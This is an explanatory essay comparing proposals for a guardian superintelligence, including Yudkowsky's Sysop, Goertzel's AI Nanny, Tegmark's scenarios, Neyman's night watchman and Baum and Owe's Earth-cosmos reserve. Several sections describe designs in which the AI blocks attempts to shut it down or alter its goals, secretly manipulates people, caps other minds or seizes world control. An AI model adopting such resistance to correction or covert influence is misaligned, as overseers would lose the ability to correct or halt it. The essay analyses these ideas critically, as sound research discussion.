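# Superintelligence that guards humanity against catastrophe and otherwise leaves it alone

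## What would it mean for an advanced AI to leave human society alone?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, including scientific research, persuasion and military planning. Most writing about superintelligence is about whether it would harm people or serve them. A smaller body of work describes one that would be much more powerful than any government, but would only protect humanity from disaster and otherwise leave people to govern themselves, quarrel and make mistakes. No such system exists, but philosophers and AI researchers have described versions of it in some detail. These versions differ in ways that would matter a great deal to anyone living under them.

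A guardian is a superintelligence whose task is to prevent catastrophe and otherwise not interfere. Writers have imagined it in two main settings, the reserve and the protectorate. A reserve sets a region aside, usually Earth, for unmodified human life while AI acts elsewhere. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) proposes keeping Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life and turning the rest of the reachable universe into whatever has the most moral value. In a protectorate, the guardian holds overriding power against certain threats and leaves other affairs to humans. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Eric Neyman, 2025) proposes a protectorate in which an AI has the narrow job of keeping world peace. One guardian could run both, because a reserve is defined by place and a protectorate by which matters the guardian handles.

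The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It doesn't specify whether these are the values of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole. Control is the ability to influence a system's behaviour, including by adjusting or halting it. Most people and most governments would be unable to halt a guardian, so their safety would depend on its alignment and on whose values its builders had in mind. Neyman assumes that engineers have largely solved the alignment problem. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, assumed less and argued that a limited guardian would be easier to build than an AI fit to remake the world well.

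Some legislators would forbid building such a guardian. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by the U.S. politicians Sanders and Casar that is not yet law, defines superintelligence more loosely than above, as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Its alternative definition covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A guardian strong enough to stop every army on Earth would meet that definition however gentle its instructions, because the definition depends on a system's capabilities rather than its purpose.

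### Three promises

Descriptions of a guardian AI tend to conflate three promises. The guardian will stop catastrophes (prevention), and it will leave everything else to people (non-interference). People and their institutions will also stay unmodified (preservation), so people will remain biologically human and keep governments, families and faiths of their own making.

Suppose a country votes in a fair referendum to let adults rebuild their own brains with implants and gene editing. Under non-interference, the guardian must allow it. Under preservation, the guardian must stop it, since the country may have few unmodified humans within a generation or two. Under prevention, the guardian's response depends on whether the altered citizens could make weapons or machines that endanger everyone else.

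Suppose the citizens instead vote to build a second superintelligence. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) quotes a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in". Even if both conditions were met, a guardian with orders to block rivals would have to overrule the scientists and the voters, or accept that it might soon lose the power to prevent any catastrophe.

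Preservation is also ambiguous. It could mean that the guardian only refrains from altering people, which adds nothing to non-interference, or that it keeps them unaltered, if necessary against their wishes, which contradicts non-interference. In Baum and Owe's account, preserving humanity allows it to change and rules out only its extinction. They set aside unclear cases, such as people who copy their minds into computers.

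Those cases may not stay rare. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a scenario where superintelligence arrives gradually and is somewhat kind, yet most biological humans die or die out within about 10 to 80 years. Some of them move into computers with doubtful consent, or leave their humanity behind faster than they would like. The post offers this as a guess and assumes a world without very robust safeguards. Still, it is a real possibility, and a promise of non-interference would not exclude it, because humans could almost disappear without anyone attacking them.

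Institutions raise a similar difficulty. A reader replying to Neyman observed that states now bargain knowing that war is available as a last resort. If a guardian ruled out war, every negotiation would have a different fallback, with new winners and losers, even if the guardian never intervened. A guardian that people know about therefore could not leave political institutions exactly as it found them.

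### The choices every version must make

Somebody has to decide which harms the AI should prevent, and proposals differ widely. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures by the physicist Max Tegmark, including one with a Gatekeeper, an AI that interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence. Its job does not include preventing war or plague. Neyman's night watchman would stop invasions, genocides and bioterrorism but leave single murders to the police. Goertzel's AI Nanny would go much further and help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Neyman's list starts with keeping the peace but grows to include blocking premature claims to outer space, dictatorships that entrench themselves with AI, and extortion in negotiations between countries. There is a decent argument for each addition, so it may be hard to keep the list short.

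A guardian must also decide how probable a harm has to be before it acts. Because it cannot wait for certainty, it needs a catastrophe threshold, a level of expected harm (probability multiplied by size) above which it intervenes. If the threshold were two million expected deaths, the guardian would stop an experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, because the expected toll is eight million. It would not stop a civil war that was certain to kill one million. Many people would find it hard to accept both decisions, even though they follow from the same rule.

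If the guardian stops a thousand experiments that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, about 999 of them would have done no harm, and nobody outside could tell which. Its decisions also depend on the time span it considers, because a risk of one in a thousand each year comes to nearly one in ten over a century. And if the guardian counts the future generations who would never live if humanity went extinct, even a tiny chance of extinction will meet almost any threshold for intervening.

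A guardian can help those who ask, such as a government that wants a better crop or a patient who wants a drug, without overriding anybody. But if it granted every request, it would soon be running much of medicine and the economy, and if it refused them all, it would let people die whom it could easily save. A middle course requires rules about who may ask (a patient, a parliament, most of humanity) and what happens when others object. Goertzel would give the AI Nanny a strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand. This would protect majorities from unwelcome help, but not minorities.

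Proposals differ on whether people should know the guardian exists. Neyman's night watchman works openly. It would warn a government preparing an invasion that the attack will fail and, if the warning did not work, destroy weapons without injuring anyone. This kind of deterrence depends on people knowing about the guardian. Tegmark's Protector God, in Conn's summary, hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of control over their own destiny. That feeling falls short of human autonomy as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, which is an effective capacity to form and act on one's own beliefs and goals, free from undue outside influence and with meaningful options. Knowing about the guardian would not settle the dispute over whether people could have that capacity under it, or whether its mere power to interfere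 at will would amount to domination.

Proposals also differ on whether the guardian ever steps down. Goertzel's AI Nanny must hand over the world after 200 years, a limit he chose for convenience, but it hands over to a more intelligent AI rather than a human government. Neyman would let a consensus of the world's major powers amend the night watchman's duties or retire it, and would keep the names of today's powers out of the rules in case they no longer matter in a century. The Gatekeeper has no end date and, in Conn's summary, holds back technological progress for ever. If a guardian is easy to retire, somebody may retire it at a dangerous moment or for private advantage. If it can never be retired, the founders' judgement binds everyone who comes after them. This is a form of lock-in, in which a set of values or institutions persists because nothing can any longer change it.

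These decisions constrain one another. People cannot petition a guardian they do not know about, and they cannot vote to retire it either.

### Restraint, indifference and obedience

An AI might leave people alone for quite different reasons, and during an uneventful decade they might have no way to tell which one applied.

An advanced AI might leave human society alone because it doesn't care about it. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) traces the risks of AI to indifference rather than malevolence, and gives the precedent of the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction although nobody had set out to exterminate it. An indifferent AI would ignore an approaching asteroid, and it would stop ignoring people as soon as it had a use for their land or electricity. A little concern for people might be enough to avert the second danger. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares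 the AIs it imagines to humans who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and would not want it to die out, provided that sparing it were safe and took almost no resources. It says such minimal concern could last indefinitely if the AIs kept their own values from drifting. This falls short of guardianship, because a guardian has to protect people even when doing so takes a lot of resources.

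Restraint is different, because the AI cares how things go for people and could intervene, but holds back. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argues for building superintelligence with this disposition. It would be humble enough to accept that it might be wrong even among less able minds, and cautious enough that it would often decline to do what it thought best if that meant disruption. It would test small steps and seek the approval of others before going further. Schwitzgebel also imagines an AI shaped by the ancient Chinese philosophy of Daoism, which would view humans much as a nature lover views wild animals and let nature take its "sometimes painful course". An anonymous commenter thought this stance dangerous, since people who love wildlife also manage it, and an AI with the same attitude would have almost unlimited licence to experiment on humans.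 The objection has force, because admiring people as specimens is compatible with confining them. An AI that valued "wild" humanity could move gradually from non-interference to the strong form of preservation without noticing any change in its own motives.

The remaining possibility is an AI that leaves people alone because humans tell it to. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, writing on interest.co.nz, calls for a "humanist superintelligence" that stays controllable and never becomes an unbounded entity with total autonomy. Such an AI could do a guardian's work, but its restraint would depend on the people in charge. Tegmark calls the extreme case the Enslaved God, a confined superintelligence whose human controllers can use its wealth and technology for good or bad ends. A guardian in the full sense avoids this hazard by resisting capture, but that resistance can also put it beyond human control.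 Neyman wants the night watchman to prevent any attempt to shut it down or change its aims outside procedures agreed in advance. Without such procedures, even a guardian that behaved perfectly and that everyone had agreed to build would fit the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s description of a loss-of-control scenario, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

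### Eight test cases

General principles about guardians are easy to accept until someone applies them. The eight cases below apply them to situations that affect anywhere from one child to the whole species. In some cases no human causes the harm, in others a government does, and one involves a request rather than an emergency.

1. **An asteroid.** Astronomers find an object several kilometres wide that will strike Earth in ten years, and no government can deflect it. Nobody chose this, and nobody wants it.
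2. **An engineered pandemic.** A small group is preparing to release a virus designed to spread fast and kill most of those who catch it. To stop the group in time, the guardian must know what goes on inside private laboratories.
3. **A nuclear war.** Two governments are hours away from launching their missiles. Each is acting lawfully under its own constitution, and each believes that the other will fire first.
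4. **A civil war that kills a million people.** The fighting stays inside one country and humanity as a whole is in no danger. The two sides disagree about who should govern, so whoever stops the war also influences the answer.
5. **A tyranny in one country.** The regime threatens no neighbour. It jails and kills its opponents, and it watches its subjects so closely that they can neither remove it nor safely ask outsiders for help.
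6. **A child refused medical treatment.** The parents reject, on religious grounds, a treatment that would almost certainly save the child's life, and the local courts support them. Here the dispute is over paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good without their consent, and over who may consent for someone too young to decide.
7. **A request for a cancer cure.** Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. Patients and governments ask the guardian for a cure that it could supply with little effort.
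8. **A laboratory building a rival AI.** The new system would be strong enough to defeat the guardian or evade it. The laboratory's staff mean well, and they believe, perhaps correctly, that theirs would make the better guardian.

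## What kinds of guardian have been proposed?

Writers have described guardians since at least 2001, often while working on how humanity could survive the invention of superintelligence. These guardians differ widely in how they would treat the cancer patient, the warring governments and the laboratory with a rival AI.

### Yudkowsky's Sysop and background rules

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an early version, the Sysop (from "system operator"). A Friendly AI is one that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. Yudkowsky thought the first such AI would probably make itself the operating system of the solar system, and later of all human space. People would live as they liked within it, and the Sysop would step in when one person tried to abuse another.

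The argument starts from a gap in Greg Egan's 1998 novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are minds running on computers, living in separate communities called polises. Everyone is at peace, but Egan doesn't explain why. If weapons beat defences, a single aggressor could start a war. But if defences are stronger, the rulers of a sealed polis could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could break in. Yudkowsky called this the "hell polis" problem.

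He also doubted that a world of many independent superintelligences would last, because each new one could be an aggressor and eventually one would be. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being an aggressor, independently of the others, a hundred of them would include at least one about 63 per cent of the time, and five hundred would do so more than 99 per cent of the time. The aggressor would overpower everyone not already protected by another superintelligence.

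Life under the Sysop need not feel supervised. People who disliked the appearance of interference could do anything they wanted with the matter they controlled, but an "illegal operation" error would appear if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. On Earth, where some people might choose to stay biological, Yudkowsky hoped the Sysop would be "utterly unobtrusive" while still making sure that nobody launched a hell polis, assimilated the neighbours or created a tormentable AI on a home computer.

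To prevent that last offence, the Sysop would have to know what was running on every computer, and it would act to protect even a single victim. This is far more than minimal intervention. In the civil war and the tyranny, it would presumably intervene at the first killing, well before the death toll reached any threshold for catastrophe.

Yudkowsky did not want programmers to install a Sysop, though. He thought a Friendly AI should adopt one only as a means to an end, and only if it expected good results. He would have no reason to favour a Sysop if someone showed that the two dangers were unreal or that a Sysop would not avert them. Some people object that nobody should trust a single entity with power, or that relying on only one is unsafe. Yudkowsky also treated these objections as claims of fact, and thought that if they were true, a Friendly AI would choose several independent civilisations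 instead. This seems right for the second objection but wrong for another on his list, that imposing any one underlying moral rule is unacceptable. People who believe this are not making a prediction, so they could accept a forecast of good results and still object.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. If Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B. Strength of feeling would count as well as numbers, so a firm, consistent wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60 per cent.

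An extrapolated wish can be unpredictable, contradict itself or be hard to explain to the person as they are now. Yudkowsky called these defects spread, muddle and distance, and argued that they should weaken the case for steering people faster than the case for preventing something. He wrote that the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant, wiser selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow. That is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have.

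A guardian needs a rule much like this one, with a high bar for directing people. The low bar for prevention is more troubling, because an AI that needs little agreement before it forbids something might forbid a great deal, and people would hardly feel left alone.

The same paper describes a society that Yudkowsky thought would be a nice place to live. The AI would choose a small set of universal background rules rather than try to optimise every detail of people's lives. The rules would work like facts of nature, as ageing does now, rather than like laws, and people could learn them all in a reasonable time. But Yudkowsky argued against building this arrangement into the AI, because the rules were complicated guesses about means and would be harder to remove once built in than to add later. If people did want such rules, a good method of extrapolating their wishes would reveal that anyway.

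Within two days he had moved the preference for prevention over steering into the same category. He reasoned that if every large change needs wide agreement, people may never manage to correct the programmers' first attempt. The final design therefore has no fixed commitment to restraint. The AI would replace itself or shut down in an orderly way if people's extrapolated wishes were against having such an AI, and people would get a more active AI if their extrapolated wishes favoured one.

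Yudkowsky also had a reason to distrust short lists of instructions, and a guardian's instructions are a short list. Suppose that the value people place on a state of the world, x, is a sum of many parts:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

An AI that had rough copies of only the first ten parts would disregard the other 235. It might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty, as the robots do in the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*. The instruction "and otherwise do not interfere" is meant to protect all the missing parts without listing them, which works only if the AI can tell what counts as interference.

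In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky gave a simpler picture, in which a beneficial superintelligence would set up a world that works by better rules, then fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally vanish when nobody needed it. This was a personal wish. He described himself as strongly individualistic, and his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf.

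For that reason he considered himself "barred" from programming the wish into an AI. He argued that programmers should not impose their own values, including a love of independence, on a system that will shape everyone's future. They may instead write a procedure by which the AI looks for the views people would settle on after reflection, then replaces its own code with whatever has the most coherent support among them.

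The economist Robin Hanson objected that the desire for a fair procedure is still the programmer's own, and that many people would regard an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as "an act of war against them", however generous the procedure. Yudkowsky replied that cutting a pie into fair portions is morally quite different from grabbing all of it. This answers the charge of selfishness, but whoever divides the pie has still decided for everyone, without their consent, that it will be divided.

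### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel thought that Yudkowsky's plan needed breakthroughs nobody knew how to make, and proposed the AI Nanny as a stopgap. He called it mildly superhuman, although the gap he had in mind was the one between apes and humans. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems all over the world. It would also control a massive force of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and other buildings. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve a set of preprogrammed goals:

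1. It has a strong inhibition against changing these goals.
2. It has a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence.
3. It must cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
5. It must prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
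6. It has a strong inhibition against actions with results that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance.
7. It must be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Preventing catastrophe is not among these goals. The Nanny would stop an engineered pandemic because it would interfere with abolishing disease and death, and it would stop a rival AI because the rival could take away its control. It would ban technologies that threaten its work, which could include some that endanger nobody. For example, it might ban a form of encryption that it could not read.

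The duty to abolish disease and scarcity also makes the Nanny more than a minimal guardian. It would cure cancer without waiting for patients to ask, and it could hardly end scarcity without reorganising much of the world's farming, building and manufacturing. Each added duty also gives it more to protect, so it would have to prevent more technologies.

Goertzel's case has five premises:

1. Halting the advance of technology is impracticable.
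2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will increasingly lack the ability to monitor technology worldwide and forestall disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology with a high and predictable chance of launching a good Singularity, a transformation of the world by intelligence far beyond the human level.
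5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

Small groups are growing more powerful and human monitoring is weak, which makes a case for some kind of watcher. The argument for building a Nanny before a fully Friendly AI is that it would be easier to build, and the reason for having it leave is a dislike of lasting constraints. Goertzel compared it to government, which people find offensive but put up with because the alternative is worse. But governments depend on the people they rule for taxes, soldiers and clerks. A Nanny with its own robots would need none of these, so people could not restrain it by refusing to cooperate.

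The 200 years would give people time to study their options in safety. If they had no reliable plan by the end, they could launch the Nanny again. If they found one after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which Goertzel thought tolerable because nobody would be dying in the meantime. His journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), relaxed this limit, suggesting that the Nanny might delay the Singularity until humanity understood it better, or prevent it permanently.

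A commenter on Goertzel's essay doubted that the Nanny would be built in time, because other groups would be building their own AIs meanwhile. The commenter called the outcome a coin toss. Goertzel's first premise, that nobody can halt technology, supports this objection, since it implies that nobody can hold back the competing projects until the Nanny is ready.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the premise about difficulty, arguing that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. Goertzel's list gives them some support. To obey the sixth goal, the Nanny must predict what most people would oppose if they knew more, which is a small version of the extrapolation Yudkowsky wanted.

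Goertzel had already rejected a stronger version of the complaint in 2011, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. He replied that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself into something far more intelligent. He argued that a Nanny does not rewrite itself in that way, so building one is "merely" a very large problem of science and engineering. A commenter on *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* agreed that building a Nanny would probably take less understanding than building a Friendly AI whose goals stay stable as it modifies itself.

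Both sides could be right about what they describe, because Goertzel's Nanny avoids the problem of keeping a goal stable through self-modification but still needs a safe goal. How much this helps depends on which problem is harder. In 2004 Yudkowsky called keeping a well-specified goal stable relatively straightforward in theory. He thought the hard part was specifying a goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity. If he was right, Goertzel's design avoids only the easier problem and helps little.

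### Gatekeepers, hidden gods and Guardian AI

If Goertzel did not object to lasting constraints, the Nanny would have no reason to leave and would start to resemble Tegmark's Gatekeeper. In Conn's summary, the Gatekeeper's world includes cyborgs and plenty of helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans. Technology therefore stops permanently, but well above today's level. The Gatekeeper has the narrowest task of any guardian, which is to prevent a rival superintelligence. It would shut down a laboratory building one, but it would not stop an asteroid from striking.

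The case for a Gatekeeper is that ordinary people might seldom notice it. Tegmark's list includes other ways to prevent superintelligence, such as a human surveillance state that bans some AI research and a return to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish, but people would feel the effects of either every day. The Gatekeeper's great disadvantage is that somebody must build one superintelligence, and get it right, to prevent another.

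The Protector God has a much wider task, which is to maximise human happiness. It holds back only because people are happier when they feel in control. It could deflect the asteroid decades before any astronomer noticed the danger. The nuclear war would be harder to stop in secret. With hours left, the AI might have to fake a malfunction or change a general's mind, and the survivors would wrongly think a person had freely decided to stop the war. Tegmark also imagines a Zookeeper, an all-powerful AI whose humans feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. People are happier under the Protector God, but an AI has final control in both worlds.

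A more demanding proposal, posted to an online forum in 2024, describes a system called Guardian AI. It starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that beyond some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly destroy itself unless it takes extraordinary precautions. The proposal argues that humanity would not survive a first mistake, so somebody must eliminate every existential risk in advance and without error. This would require predicting every dangerous development, preparing defences before the danger arrives, watching the whole world and having overwhelming power to act. According to the proposal, human biology makes all this impossible for people, and even a police force of enhanced humans would come too late.

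The hope that superintelligent AI will solve humanity's existential threats is fairly common. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, records six chains of reasoning to that conclusion from five speakers. The chains start with dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens and end with an AI that can neutralise them, but none includes a step about what the AI should leave alone.

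The 2024 proposal has the same gap, and requiring perfection makes it worse. A guardian that must eliminate every existential risk has no catastrophe threshold, because any chance above zero is too high. It may also have to guide particular people towards safer behaviour based on a prediction, before they have done anything wrong. And because it must stay stronger than everyone else, it would permanently cap the intelligence of all other AIs and living beings, including humans. In the proposal, the cap is expected to be so high that nobody would suffer from it. But the guardian would still limit what people could ever become, which is hard to reconcile with non-interference.

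### Restraint from humility or self-interest

In *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel starts with the AI's character, modeling it on a philosophy professor who knows far more about Kant than the students do but accepts that a student may be right on some point. Schwitzgebel also wants the AI to be multilateral, meaning that it seeks approval from both humans and superintelligences with different designs, without manipulating either.

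Schwitzgebel argues against the idea that an agent should bring about whatever outcome it calculates to be best. If 99 out of 100 people think B is better than A, but any one of the 100 can bring about A alone, the single dissenter decides for everyone. He also draws on Edmund Burke, the critic of the French Revolution, who held that existing institutions have at least survived for a long time, while sudden change has consequences nobody can foresee.

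According to Schwitzgebel, this would often hold even for a superintelligence if others like it existed. To predict another superintelligence, it might have to work through all of the other's reasoning, while each reacted to the other. This is a strong objection to a Guardian AI that must foresee everything, unless it keeps every other mind much weaker than itself, which may be why its proposer wanted the cap.

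A humble superintelligence would probably handle the request for a cancer cure well. It could offer the drug, test it in one place, wait for reactions and then extend it. It would handle the nuclear war badly, because it would have only hours to consult two governments that each expected the other to fire. Schwitzgebel was describing how to make a superintelligence less dangerous, and gave it no duty to prevent anything. To serve as a guardian, it would need an exception for emergencies, and somebody would have to define them.

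Jared Harris, commenting on the post, welcomed the humble professor without reservation but thought the Daoist nature lover "potentially unstable". An AI that admired humanity as a wild thing might come to preserve natural beauty against people's wishes, or manipulate them invisibly, like the leader in the saying whose people believe they did everything themselves. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. Harris evidently also wrote the anonymous warning about a licence to experiment on humans, and added there that an AI embedded in human society would have to treat people as ends in themselves.

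This is awkward for guardians in general, because the professor stays humble by arguing with students, and a guardian that keeps out of human affairs has fewer such arguments. As it withdraws further, its position becomes more like the nature lover's.

A superintelligence might also hold back out of self-interest. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes an AI that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humanity, and argues that humans could escape catastrophe if it were patient enough. Such an AI would have an "encompassing interest" in human affairs, meaning that it gains when people prosper because it can take a share. Suppose it can either seize everything now, worth 100, and leave people unable to produce any more, or take 20 this year and every year after. If it values each year's takings at a fraction d of the previous year's, the yearly share is worth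 20/(1 − d) in total, which is more than 100 when d is above 0.8.

This AI would have reason to stop a plague or a war, since both would reduce its income. But it would protect people only while they produced something it wanted, and a superintelligence with its own factories might soon want nothing from them. It would also have no reason to respect their freedom, except where freedom made them more productive.

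### The proposals compared

Neyman's night watchman, proposed in 2025, has a narrower job than the AI Nanny but a wider one than the Gatekeeper. It is the only one of these guardians with a stated procedure for governments to amend its duties or retire it.

| Proposal | Threats covered | Help given | Limit on technology | Visibility | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's Sysop | Aggression and abuse, down to a single victim | Offers people uploading and a share of the solar system | Blocks harmful uses | Unobtrusive | Not specified |
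| Yudkowsky's background rules | Whatever the better rules exclude, perhaps including ageing | The rules themselves | Not specified | Silent, but people can learn the rules | Vanishes when nobody needs it |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Technologies that threaten its goals | Helps to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Blocks threatening technologies and delays the Singularity | Not specified, but hard to miss | 200 years in the 2011 version, possibly never in the 2012 version |
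| Tegmark's Gatekeeper | Another superintelligence | None | Halts progress permanently | Not specified | Never |
| Tegmark's Protector God | Whatever reduces human happiness | Secret help that preserves people's feeling of control | Not specified | Hidden | Not specified |
| The 2024 Guardian AI | Every existential risk | Defensive technologies | Caps the intelligence of all other minds | Not specified, but an international body would appoint it | Never |
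| Neyman's night watchman | War, genocide, bioterrorism and some abuses of power | Little beyond keeping the peace | Destroys weapons if warnings fail | Open | None fixed; major powers can retire it by consensus |
| Schwitzgebel's humble superintelligence | None specified | Small steps that others support | Not specified | Open, since it seeks approval | Not specified |

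## Could Earth be a human reserve while AI uses the rest of space?

In a reserve, people would keep Earth and AI would get nearly everything else, whereas most of the guardians described so far would act wherever people lived. The most detailed case for this arrangement is the Earth-cosmos binary, which Baum and Owe set out in a 2022 preprint. The final version appeared in *Futures* in April 2026 under Baum's name alone. In *Publications*, an online list of papers, Baum calls it a "rough proposal" for what humanity should do with the cosmos if it gets the opportunity.

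### The Earth-cosmos binary

The preprint starts with a genie that will grant humanity one wish. The genie must obey the laws of physics, but it can rearrange planets and send spacecraft to distant stars. It cannot do its own moral reasoning, so people must tell it what to value. If they asked for as much happiness as possible, it might kill everyone and use the matter to build something better at being happy. Baum and Owe call this radical optimisation, which means completely rearranging something to maximise a chosen measure of value. They think advanced AI could one day give people powers close to the genie's.

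Under the binary, people would ask the genie to radically optimise everything except Earth and its surroundings. Baum and Owe leave three variables open. The boundary could enclose the solar system or the whole Milky Way. Beyond it, the AI could aim at happiness, biodiversity or a mixture of values. On Earth, life could go on much as it does now, perhaps with some large improvements from the new technology. Most of what a guardian does falls under this last variable, so the binary is compatible with a night watchman that stops wars, an AI Nanny or no guardian at all.

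Novelists and futurists had the idea first. In Egan's *Diaspora*, Earth belongs to biological and enhanced humans, while minds running on computers live across the solar system. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested in *Robot* (1998) that AIs and enhanced humans should pursue their goals away from Earth and leave it to ordinary humans. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), AIs instead occupy Earth and the inner solar system and push humans outwards. This is plausible too, since sunlight is strongest near the Sun. Baum and Owe also trace the idea to proposals for parks on other planets, which settlers would leave in their original state.

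The closest forerunner is a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, quoted in Haggstrom (2014). Bostrom imagines an AI that maximises pleasure by turning the reachable universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient source of pleasure, so everybody would probably die. His compromise is for the AI to convert "everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way", which would be nearly as good by the AI's own measure.

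### Arguments for and against the division

Baum and Owe use the same reasoning. Some people believe humanity should make the universe as good as possible, even if that means replacing humans with something better. Others believe that humans and other life on Earth should continue. Keeping Earth for humans and leaving the rest of space to AI would give each side almost everything it wants, because Earth is such a small part of the universe. Vladimir Nesov estimates in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that about four billion galaxies are reachable, so even the whole Milky Way would be one part in four billion. People who want to preserve life on Earth would give up little that they now use, since humans have sent only five probes towards interstellar space.

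*Superintelligence 8*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, estimates that humanity could use the reachable universe to run at least 10⁵⁸ human lives as computer simulations. Even one galaxy's share of that, one part in four billion, is more than 10⁴⁸ lives. Someone who thinks every possible life counts equally would consider it an enormous sacrifice to keep one galaxy as it is.

Baum and Owe admit they cannot definitively reject this objection. They compare it to the view that turning a desert into a forest is better than preserving the desert. They also agree that it is wrong to favour humans just for being human, so they cannot use the easiest defence of a human reserve. They instead argue that preservation may have value of its own, and that it seems unfair to ask people to bring about the deaths of everyone they love.

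An AI that shared human values would face the same choice. *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma* points out that putting people alive today first means giving up whatever else could have been achieved, even if the AI is aligned. A reader replied that people who keep giving up what they have for something bigger later will never enjoy any of it. This is a good reason to stop sacrificing at some point, but it does not show that the AI should stop before sacrificing Earth.

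The political argument for reserving Earth for humans and leaving the rest of space to AI is that it might prevent a war. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that humans would divide bitterly over whether to build AIs that could replace them. Rival groups might also fight to build advanced AI on their own terms. Both sides might accept a plan to build the technology without threatening people on Earth. If they could not agree on what to optimise, they could divide space into regions and give one to each moral outlook. But the deal would help only if everyone trusted the AI to respect the boundary, and most of those affected could not be consulted because they would not yet exist.

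The binary also hedges against mistakes. An AI told to maximise happiness might misunderstand and fill the universe with smiley faces, but if it left Earth alone, Earth would still have value. Baum and Owe note that the boundary might fail, and then Earth would be lost too. This risk weakens the hedge considerably, because an AI that misunderstands "happiness" might also misunderstand "Earth and its surroundings".

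Other critics would leave the whole universe alone because they see value in natural processes, even on lifeless planets. Some also think it wrong to impose values from Earth on other worlds. Baum and Owe reply that nobody would think it good to turn Earth into another dead planet, so turning dead planets into something like Earth is probably an improvement. This argument will not persuade anyone who values a planet for its natural history rather than for the life on it.

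People and optimised beings could instead live side by side. The optimised beings could help solve problems on Earth, and they might enjoy keeping humans as pets or historical specimens. Baum and Owe doubt that Earth would still be Earth then, and suggest that beings who liked humans as pets might like the planet even more as a wildlife preserve. Baum and Owe would allow a slightly blurred boundary between Earth and the rest of space. That matters for the cancer patients among the test cases, because a sealed reserve would cut them off from a cure.

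Reserving Earth for humans while AI uses the rest of space might be the best arrangement even if no compromise were needed, if preservation is worth most where there is life. Baum and Owe call their overall case "strong but not definitive".

### What would the reserve cost?

Unlike the genie, which does as people ask, a superintelligence that nobody controlled would keep a reserve only if it had a reason to. Whether people got one would depend on how much the AI would have to give up and whether it cared enough to do so. Whether people would lose something large by living there is a separate question.

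The best-known estimate of what an AI would give up by sparing Earth concerns sunlight. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, explains why power stations on Earth would not be enough. All the deuterium in the oceans, a fusion fuel, would yield only about half a day's worth of the Sun's output. If the AI released even 1 per cent of the Sun's power on Earth, the heat would destroy the surface within days.

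The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at Earth's distance d its light covers a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share of the light is therefore:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m / 2.99 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

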